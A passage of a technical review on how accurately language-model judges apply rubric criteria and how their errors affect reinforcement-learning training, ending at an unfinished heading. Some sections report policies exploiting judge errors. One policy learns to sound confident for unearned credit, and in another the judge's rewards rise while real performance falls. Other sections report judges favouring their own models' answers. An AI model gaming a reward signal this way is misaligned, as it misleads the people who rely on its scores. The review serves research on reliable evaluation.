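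Agreement varied widely by criterion. Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with human experts on whether a student recognized that a nitrogen atom is hybridized (kappa 0.91). Agreement was poor on whether a student fully explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy (0.32), and no better than chance on whether a student inferred from whole-number ratios that matter comes in indivisible units (0.03). These figures rest on about 30 answers each, but they suggest that judges can check stated facts more reliably than links between ideas, which make up most of a rubric for reasoning.

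The judge did worst on "partially explains" the energy relationship, where it matched the teaching assistants on only 15.6% of answers. *AutoRubric* attributes this to the general difficulty of partial credit, but a simpler cause seems to be that the judge saw each criterion alone and couldn't know that full and partial explanations were alternatives. A full explanation earned 2 points under a separate criterion, and a partial one earned 1. The eight criteria add up to 8.9 points, but no student scored above 7.9, so the teaching assistants apparently never awarded both. The judge could reasonably decide that a student who fully explains the relationship also partially explains it.

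In the chemistry data, the teaching assistants flagged errors such as a miscalculated core charge. *AutoRubric* could also have used these flags to test how well judges handle penalties, but it left them out. The HealthBench criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch used include no penalties either. ResearchRubrics contains penalties, but Sharma and colleagues don't report agreement on them separately.

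### Are the heavier criteria judged better?

A wrong verdict on a 5-point criterion distorts the score more than one on a 1-point criterion, but there is little sign that judges are more accurate on criteria worth more points. *AutoRubric* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts with Gemini 3 Flash's on 931 criteria for research reports, each applied to three systems.

| Weight | Verdicts compared | Agreement between the two judges | Kappa |
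|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least on the optional extras, but they agreed no more on core findings than on supporting points. Agreement does not show that the verdicts are correct, because two judges can make the same mistake.

*AutoRubric* compares Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with human labels on the chemistry answers. Eight criteria were worth about 2 points and 19 were worth about 1. Averaging its kappas gives 0.55 for the heavier criteria and 0.51 for the lighter ones. Accuracy was instead lower for the heavier criteria (78.5%) than for the lighter ones (82.4%), partly because nearly every student met some of the 1-point criteria. On one of these, the judge matched 93.1% of the labels with a kappa of 0. There were too few answers per criterion for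 either gap to be evidence of a real difference.

### Errors that judges share

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a developer could combine several judges and let the majority correct individual errors. Peng and colleagues found some support for this approach. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. They conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable.

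However, good judges make few errors, so their errors would overlap even less if they were unrelated. Based on their balanced accuracy, these three judges are wrong about 7% of the time on reports and 13% on coding records. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 4% on reports and 7% on coding records. The observed overlap is roughly three to four times as high.

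Rao and Callison-Burch found much more overlap in errors on graded criteria. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors and checked what the three language-model judges had decided. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be errors, since the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated. On HealthBench's true-or-false criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

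Pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge. Comparing a training judge with stronger models instead of people is also a less reliable check, because the stronger models may approve the same mistakes.

### Mathematical proofs

Most of the evidence on proofs concerns a single overall mark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the grader and human judgement, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. Across 170 of the developers' internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

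A grader's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores across systems even when many of its marks on individual proofs are wrong. A grader that gave every proof one point too many would still rank all the systems correctly and have a correlation of 1. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* recommends using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking when the mark for a particular proof matters.

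ProofAutoGrader's mistakes are concentrated in "almost" correct proofs, the kind of solution that developers want step scoring to catch. *Hyperagents* (2026) finds that the grader recognized 91.67% of correct proofs but also marked 98 almost correct proofs as fully correct. An AI system automatically developed a revised grader that reduced this number to 70 but recognized fewer of the correct proofs.

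Pass-or-fail accuracy is inflated here too when one verdict is much more common than the other. About 30% of the olympiad-style solutions in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) pass, so a judge that failed every solution would agree with the human graders 71.5% of the time.

*IMProofBench* (2025) comes closer to a rubric, because its human graders answered eight yes-or-no questions about each research-level proof. When several people graded the same work, they agreed on 93.7% of verdicts about whether the final result was correct, but on only 66.7% about whether the logic was incorrect. The lower figure would mean a kappa of 0.33 if each grader saw faulty logic in half of the proofs, or 0.11 if each saw it in a quarter. Some graders had marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists. A single expert's verdict on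 the logic is therefore a poor standard for a judge of research mathematics, though competition problems are probably easier to grade.

The best evidence on individual steps is still the earlier Hard2Verify result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the faulty steps. No published study seems to have compared a current judge with mathematicians on rubric criteria for worked solutions.

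### RLCER's own judge

Sheng and colleagues do not appear to have compared their judge's verdicts with human labels. RLCER's filter does not replace that comparison. If the judge marked "lays out each case clearly" True whenever it judged the answer correct, regardless of the layout, those verdicts could easily pass the filter.

Results for other small judges don't show how accurate RLCER's judge is, since Qwen3.5-9B came close to the best models on research reports and Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing. RLCER's judge has about half as many parameters as either, although its training on a stronger model's verdicts may make up for its size. Checking its accuracy directly would not be very expensive. If mathematicians labelled 300 verdicts, each from a different solution, they could estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 5 percentage points.

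## Does the judge repeat itself, and what sways it?

Current judges usually give the same true-or-false verdict when run again, but this consistency is not evidence that the verdict is right. Averaging several runs reduces random errors, which vary from run to run, but not systematic errors, which the judge makes every time. Researchers have traced systematic errors to the layout of the prompt, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it.

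### Repeating a verdict

Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same professional tasks, and it agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria (kappa 0.943). It agreed less with the experts (kappa 0.581), matching about 79% of their verdicts if True and False are about equally common.

Two runs of the judge disagree on 2.8% of criteria, which limits how much of its disagreement with experts can be random. If a judge departs from its usual verdict with probability e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so e must average between 1.4% and 2.8%. A majority vote over many runs could therefore change at most about 3% of the verdicts. About 21% differ from the experts', so most of the disagreement would remain.

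When Rao and Callison-Burch sent the Decider the same requests again a few minutes later, it returned identical verdicts and probabilities, even though it gets about a fifth of the chemistry criteria wrong.

A judge can give repeatable scores because it doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, mark answers to 24 Taiwanese exam questions three times. The marks varied least between runs on six questions, mostly essays, that had no published rubric. On those questions, the judges gave almost every answer a similar mark.

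Graded marks seem less repeatable than true-or-false verdicts. In Lin's study, 73% of repeated marks were identical. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna matched on 71 of 82 verdicts, mostly on graded criteria. Binary criteria therefore probably reduce random inconsistency, although two runs are also more likely to match by chance when there are only two possible answers.

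Repeated voting helps when the judge is very inconsistent. Peng and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy more on long coding records than on research reports, and that three to five votes gave most of the benefit.

### The order of the options and of the criteria

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor certain positions in a list. They used six open models and four datasets (stories, news summaries and two sets of chat answers). In the first experiment, the judge chose one of five marks, each with a written description. They presented every text with the marks in ten different orders, so each mark appeared in each position twice. A judge that ignores the order should choose each position 20% of the time.

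| Judge | First option: stories | First option: summaries | Last option: stories | Last option: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 18.4% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 11.5% | 29.3% | 31.4% |

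The preference for an option's position depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B favors the first option, Gemma-3-27B strongly favors the last, and GPT-OSS-120B has almost no preference. A developer therefore can't correct for it with one rule for all judges.

Position bias remains when the judge has only two options. The researchers' measure of bias then equals the difference between how often the judge chooses the first position and how often it chooses the second. For Gemma-3-27B, this difference was 0.172, a split of about 59% to 41%. A text whose verdict doesn't depend on the order contributes equally to both positions, so the order must have decided the verdict on at least 17% of the texts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the minimum was 3.5%.

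These two options were still marks with descriptions. A true-or-false criterion has no such list to reorder, but the prompt has to mention either True or False first. No experiment here tested whether that order matters.

The second experiment is closer to RLCER's format. The judge marked a story on six criteria, or a summary on four, in one call and without giving reasons. Changing the order of the criteria changed the marks in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement marks for stories were 0.52 points above their average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

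Binary criteria don't remove this second bias, because a judge given a whole rubric still reads it in some order. In the interference study's tests on medical conversations, reordering the rubric changed about one in ten true-or-false verdicts, even for the better judges.

### What a new order does to a ranking

Small shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once with the marks in their usual order and once by averaging over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

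These figures may overstate the effect of bias, because some of the changes may only be broken ties. In the usual order, a judge gives whole-number marks, so several answers can tie for first place, whereas averaging over ten orders separates most of them. Still, training on such marks would reward different answers depending on an arbitrary choice of layout.

Averaging over different orders brought the marks closer to human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge mostly gave the same marks each time. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, so a developer can shuffle the list three times.

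Changing the instructions did less. The researchers measured the strength of the position preference under several prompts, relative to the ordinary one.

| Change to the prompt | Strength of the preference (ordinary prompt = 1) |
|---|---|
| Describe the marks in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Show the judge its first mark and ask again | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
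| Add two worked reference points | 0.66 |

The worked reference points look useful, but a clear preference remained in nearly every test even with them. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't help, and more reasoning effort didn't help reliably. All of this evidence comes from marks on stories, summaries and chat answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for mathematical solutions.

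### Turning the scale upside down

Judges can also be influenced by the numbers used on the scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on five benchmarks. They kept the descriptions of the marks but reversed the numbers, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. To compare the two scales, they converted each reversed mark s to 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should then give the same result on both scales.

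The researchers also ran the ordinary scale twice to measure random inconsistency. They defined the bias as

agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and a converted reversed run.

The table gives three results on news summaries.

| Judge | Two ordinary runs agree | Ordinary and reversed runs agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
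| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |

Gemma-4-31B gives almost identical scores when it repeats a judgment, but many of its scores change when the scale is reversed. GPT-5.4's scores vary more between repeats, but reversing the scale hardly affects them. A developer who chose between them for repeatability would therefore pick the more biased judge.

The difference exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It tended to be larger for a summary's coherence and relevance than for its consistency with the original article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text, but this doesn't explain all of the results. For example, the direction of the scale also had a large effect on safety criteria, which were fairly explicit.

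Averaging the ordinary and reversed marks raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs of answers, by at most 3.3 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties. The method doubles the number of calls.

A similar bias may affect true-or-false verdicts when a criterion is worded as a penalty, because True is then the bad outcome, as 5 is on the reversed scale. Kim and colleagues did not test true-or-false verdicts. The closest evidence is the earlier test with reversed HealthBench criteria, in which the judge reversed fewer than a third of its verdicts.

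### Longer solutions and confident ones

Longer answers often score higher, which may be because they are more complete rather than because judges are biased towards length. In Lin's study, the correlation between an answer's length and its score on the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. However, Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored about the same on average, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for covering more of the rubric, and that these answers happened to be longer.

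This is reasonable but not conclusive, because no human marked Sonnet's answers, and if they were somewhat worse, a bonus for length could have hidden it. A cleaner test adds padding to an answer without adding substance. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred the padded version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the original (−0.12). These judges chose between two answers and didn't use a list of criteria.

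People's marks can be swayed by length too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B's overall marks on one set of essays depended less on length than human marks did.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) has the most relevant results for mathematics. It tested reward models, which are networks that give a whole answer a single score, on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

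| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Four of the five judges did better when the correct solution was concise, and only DeBERTa did better when it was wordy, so a developer shouldn't assume that every judge favors length. The researchers' correction for length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy correct solutions to 75.5% without lowering it on concise ones. It left DeBERTa at about 46% on both kinds, slightly worse than guessing, so DeBERTa's apparent skill seems to have been a preference for long answers.

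Binary criteria probably reduce the direct effect of a solution's length on its score, because the judge has to look for something specific. But length can still raise the score if most of the criteria award points for merits, because a longer solution has more chances to earn them, even if the judge decides every criterion correctly. A penalty for irrelevant steps would offset this.

None of these studies pads a worked solution and counts how many true-or-false verdicts change, and none tests the effect of a confident tone. A simple test of tone would be to add phrases such as "clearly" and "it is easy to see" to a flawed proof and have the judge apply the same criteria again.

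### A judge's own family

Judges sometimes favor answers from their own model or from related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with true-or-false criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote answers, and each model judged all the answers. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 2.

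A program could check each criterion, so there was no doubt about the right verdict. On simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be clear evidence. On code, where the judge decided whether a program would pass a given test, eight judges clearly favored their own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20.

GPT-5's figure sounds worse than it is, because the judge was right on 97% of the code criteria overall and rarely passed other models' failures. The ratio may also be partly due to stronger models making subtler mistakes. When the researchers compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to between 1 and 2 in those groups, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

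A model may also overrate its own program because it repeats a mistake it made when writing it, rather than because it favors its own work. Hiding the author's name would not fix the repeated mistake.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma-3-4B scored its own almost 11 points higher, while the Llama models did not favor their own answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative points and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

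Lin found no preference among judges for their own model's answers. Luna's judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet's judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Unlike RLCER's judge, these judges had the official answer to most questions. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answers from twelve questions, scores rose by 0.074 and the judges agreed less. Removing only the criteria made no measurable difference. A judge that has the official answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself, which may keep it from repeating the writer's mistake.

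In training, a bonus that is the same for every solution would do no harm, since GRPO compares solutions from the same policy and the bonus cancels out. But missed flaws raise the scores of only the flawed solutions, which narrows the difference that training is supposed to reinforce.

Binary criteria only partly protect against this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker with binary criteria than when a judge chose between two answers, but about as strong as when the judge gave one overall score. The bias was slightly stronger when the judge assessed one criterion at a time than when it assessed the whole list together.

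### Strict and lenient judges

Whether judges are too lenient depends on the judge and the material. In *AutoRubric*, Gemini 3 Flash scored chatbot answers 0.17 higher on average than the reference labels, which a language model had written. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, most judges were stricter than people on six of seven sets of mainly graded criteria. On essays by language learners, human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while the three language-model judges each put no more than 4.2% there. That gap is somewhat exaggerated because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

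A judge limited to two verdicts can still be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they lacked detail, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected.

With true/false criteria, the judge no longer has to choose between a 3 and a 4, but it can still be strict or lenient in deciding how much explanation counts as "clear" or "sufficient". The criterion "states why the leading digit cannot be zero" leaves less room for interpretation than "explains the restrictions clearly".

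When a rubric includes penalties, leniency differs from a tendency to answer True. A lenient judge grants merits too easily and overlooks flaws, so both errors raise the score. A judge that answers True too often also grants missing merits, but it marks flaws that aren't there, which lowers the score. These errors can cancel in the total, and a developer who checks only the average score may miss them, so it is better to check merits and flaws separately.

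Telling a judge to be stricter can make it less accurate, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required each criterion to be satisfied explicitly and completely. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Developers would therefore need to test such a prompt on their own judge before using it.

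### Using several judges

A panel can reduce a bias that its members don't share. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different model families by majority vote on the simple instructions. The panel favored its members' answers less than the members favored their own when judging alone, though some self-preference remained. It was also at least as accurate as each member. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

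A weak member can make a panel worse. *AutoRubric* combined Gemini 3 Flash with two less accurate models, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 60.4% for Gemini alone to 57.1% for the panel. Voting also doesn't remove the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. Lin's panels of six were no more consistent on average than panels of two, although the worst pair was less consistent than the average pair.

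Disagreement within a panel can still be useful. When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most, self-preference fell. But this may also remove sound but difficult criteria, such as whether a step in a proof follows. Rewriting a disputed criterion and testing it again would be safer than deleting it automatically.

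## How accurate must a judge be to train a model?

Nobody has found an accuracy above which a judge is safe to use for training. One judge that agreed with stronger models on about 80% of verdicts trained medical models as well as any other judge in the same study. Another judge with almost the same agreement rate ruined every model it trained. The kind of error seems to matter more than the error rate. Training can average out random errors, but it reinforces errors that depend on features of the solutions.

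### From wrong verdicts to a wrong total

Suppose a judge says True of a fraction a of the statements that are false, and False of a fraction b of the statements that are true, and that both rates are the same for every criterion and solution. Let t_k be 1 if criterion *k* really holds and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict v_k then averages a in the second case and 1 − b in the first, so

average of v_k = a + (1 − a − b) · t_k.

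Multiplying by the points and adding up the criteria gives

average of S = a · (P − N) + (1 − a − b) · S*,

where S* is the total a perfect judge would give. The average score is therefore a constant plus a shrunken copy of the true score. Statisticians call the shrinking factor, 1 − a − b, Youden's index, or J.

For example, if the criterion "fails to check edge cases" is worth −4 points and the judge has a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a solution that never checks them loses the 4 points 80% of the time, or 3.2 points on average. A solution that does check them loses the 4 points 10% of the time, or 0.4 on average. The effective penalty for not checking is therefore 2.8 points, or 70% of 4.

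Individual totals scatter around the average. If the judge says True with probability q_k and its errors are independent, then

variance of S = Σ w_k² · q_k · (1 − q_k).

Because the points are squared, one −4 criterion adds as much variance as four −2 criteria with the same q. In the running example, the solution with two merits and the −2 flaw has a true score of 4, but its average score is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A second solution that is identical except that it also has the −4 flaw will outscore the first about 16% of the time and tie with it about 9% of the time.

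If the error rates differ between criteria, each criterion is in effect worth w_k · (1 − a_k − b_k) points. A criterion that the judge decides by coin toss is worth zero points. If the judge reads the −4 penalty as its opposite and is wrong in 90% of cases, both when the penalty applies and when it doesn't, the penalty becomes a bonus of 3.2 points for not checking.

Real judges can lose a lot of signal this way. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates in the chemistry test described earlier give a J of only 0.53.

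### What group normalisation removes

As with the scoring rules compared earlier, group normalisation removes both the constant and the shrinking factor, so errors would not affect training if they only shifted and shrank the totals.

The random scatter remains because it differs from one solution to the next, and it increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With true scores of 9, 4 and −1, the best solution has an advantage of 1.22. In a large group with the same spread of true scores, the judge above would reduce that advantage to about 0.93 on average.

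A judge's independent errors push the policy in different directions in different groups, so over many groups they should mostly cancel. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a reward that is either right or wrong. Under GRPO, the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect solutions is J/σ, where J is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If J is positive, incorrect solutions die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, incorrect solutions take over. For a judge that accepts 10% of incorrect solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, the gap is 70% of its error-free size when half the solutions are correct, but only 56% when one in ten is.

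Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, a judge's errors change how fast a model learns but not its final performance. Their experiments on Python programming support the predicted switch at J = 0, but the claim about final performance looks too optimistic for training runs of ordinary length. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in the same experiments at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on school mathematics with two small Qwen2.5 models. The gap between training with and without errors persisted even when the researchers spent much more computation on extra solutions per problem.

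### The assumption that can fail

All of this requires that the judge's errors not depend on anything the policy can change. The errors can vary from problem to problem, because GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem, but they must not vary between equally good solutions to that problem.

Suppose a judge wrongly grants a 3-point merit to 10% of the plainly written solutions that lack it, and to 40% of the confidently written ones. Among solutions that lack the merit, sounding confident then adds 0.9 points on average. Normalising scores within a group doesn't remove this bonus, because some solutions in the group get it and others don't, so the policy can learn to sound confident.

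In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a judge's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if they depend on the question or the text of the answer. In their arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning, while some systematic false positives stalled or reversed it, even when they were rare at the start. You can't tell from a judge's error rate before training which kind of error it makes.

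### Twelve judges in medicine, law and finance

The most direct evidence on rubric judges comes from Plesner and colleagues, who chose 12 training judges from the 52 models in the screening described earlier. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 HealthBench tasks, and also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 225 legal and 269 financial tasks from PRBench. The criteria had positive and negative points, and GRPO compared eight answers to each task.

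A reference panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models on tasks kept out of training. The panel can make mistakes. Its members agreed on 84.4% to 90.8% of medical criteria, depending on the pair, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be around 6%.

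The table shows seven of the judges and the scores of the models they trained on the harder medical tasks. The J column is a rough calculation from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training judge | F1 against the panel | J | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
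| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Agreement does identify the worst judge, LFM2 24B. It was close to guessing, and the two smaller policies it trained ended up worse than before. By step 49, the smallest was writing answers of about one token. In finance, where LFM2's J works out at about 0.2, the 8B policy improved from 0.23 to 0.34, though it reached 0.45 with most other judges. Both results roughly fit the theory.

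Among the better judges, agreement, measured by F1, is a weak predictor of which will train the best model. Qwen3 Next 80B had a much lower F1 than GPT-OSS-20B but trained the 8B policy about equally well. In finance, six judges with F1 scores from 0.66 to 0.80 all trained policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, while GPT-OSS-120B, with an F1 of 0.76, trained one that scored 0.38.

One likely reason is that F1 counts every wrong verdict equally, whereas GRPO only uses differences between the answers' scores. If a judge wrongly credits all eight answers with the same merit, its F1 falls but the ranking of the answers doesn't change. The same number of errors scattered at random would change the ranking.

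Plesner and colleagues also checked which measures of a judge tracked the results. When they left out the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation between judges and F1 for 47%. A judge's consistency with itself accounted for less than 1%, so consistency is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

### The judge that ruined its students

As a judge, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but the 8B policy trained with it fell from 0.16 to 0.08. This policy started as a copy of the judge, so self-grading may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation because the 4B and 1.7B policies trained with the same judge also fell below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause.

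Unanswered criteria may have played a part. Of the twelve judges in the screening, only Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-120B left any criteria unanswered, and GPT-OSS-120B did unexpectedly badly in finance. As explained earlier, bad answers can benefit if the training program counts missing verdicts as False. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only two judges and GPT-OSS-120B did well in medicine.

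The study has other limits. It had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The same panel measured agreement and scored the final policies, which favors any training judge that shares the panel's biases. In law and finance, answers grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training the limit cut off 35% to 96% of them, depending on the run. The policies were all small Qwen3 models, and none of the tasks was mathematical.

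### What grading costs

A 100-step run in this study involves grading 96,000 answers (120 tasks × 8 answers × 100 steps). The last column shows the measured cost per answer multiplied by 96,000.

| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
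| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | about $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | about $8 |

Claude cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, mostly because its price per token is higher. The number of criteria per call explains little of the difference. Claude used 3.9 times as many tokens, and would still use 1.44 times as many with the same format for both.

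Averaged over the three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. They achieved 95% of the available improvement. Policies trained with the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate, usually GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.027 below the best on average. On the full mix of medical tasks, however, they achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

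This is good evidence that a cheap judge can work well, but not that a developer could have picked the right one in advance, because Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results. They also never trained a policy with Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, so nobody knows how much spending the extra $12,000 would have improved the policy.

### Flipping verdicts on purpose

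Another way to study judge errors is to add them to the verdicts of a perfect judge. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each test resembles a true/false criterion, and running it gives the true verdict. The researchers flipped some of these verdicts at random.

The main experiment flipped every verdict on all 16 solutions to a problem at once. With 20% of these groups flipped, the policy averaged 0.884 late in training, compared with 0.890 without errors. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping 30% lowered the average by 2.0 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 8.4.

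This tolerance has a simple explanation. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it and leaves the sizes unchanged. If a fraction p of groups is reversed, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A,

which is still 60% of the original at p = 0.2. The flips did not touch a fixed penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy always had one reliable signal.

The 20% figure is wrong for rubric judges because they make mistakes on single criteria. The closest match in this study is an experiment that flipped each test verdict independently. Flipping only 10% of verdicts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854. Flipping 30% of whole groups did less damage, with a best score of 0.880. The result for single verdicts rests on two runs, but it is consistent with the formulas above, which predict that two programs that differ on one of the three tests will score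 0.27 apart on average, with a random error of about 0.24 in that gap.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked early at 0.704, then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing tests, but a smaller share of the small judge's approvals were correct. Each judge was used in only one training run.

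### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that noisy data harms training, which contradicts the view that a roughly accurate judge is good enough. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and it had improved almost as much as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys with GPT-5 Pro, a second model and some manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right.

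A model trained with answer keys that really were wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Every rate of wrong keys tested lowered the average score over five benchmarks, by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

They also tested real human mistakes. In a sample of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, they had to correct 372. Five larger models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

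### Why the findings conflict

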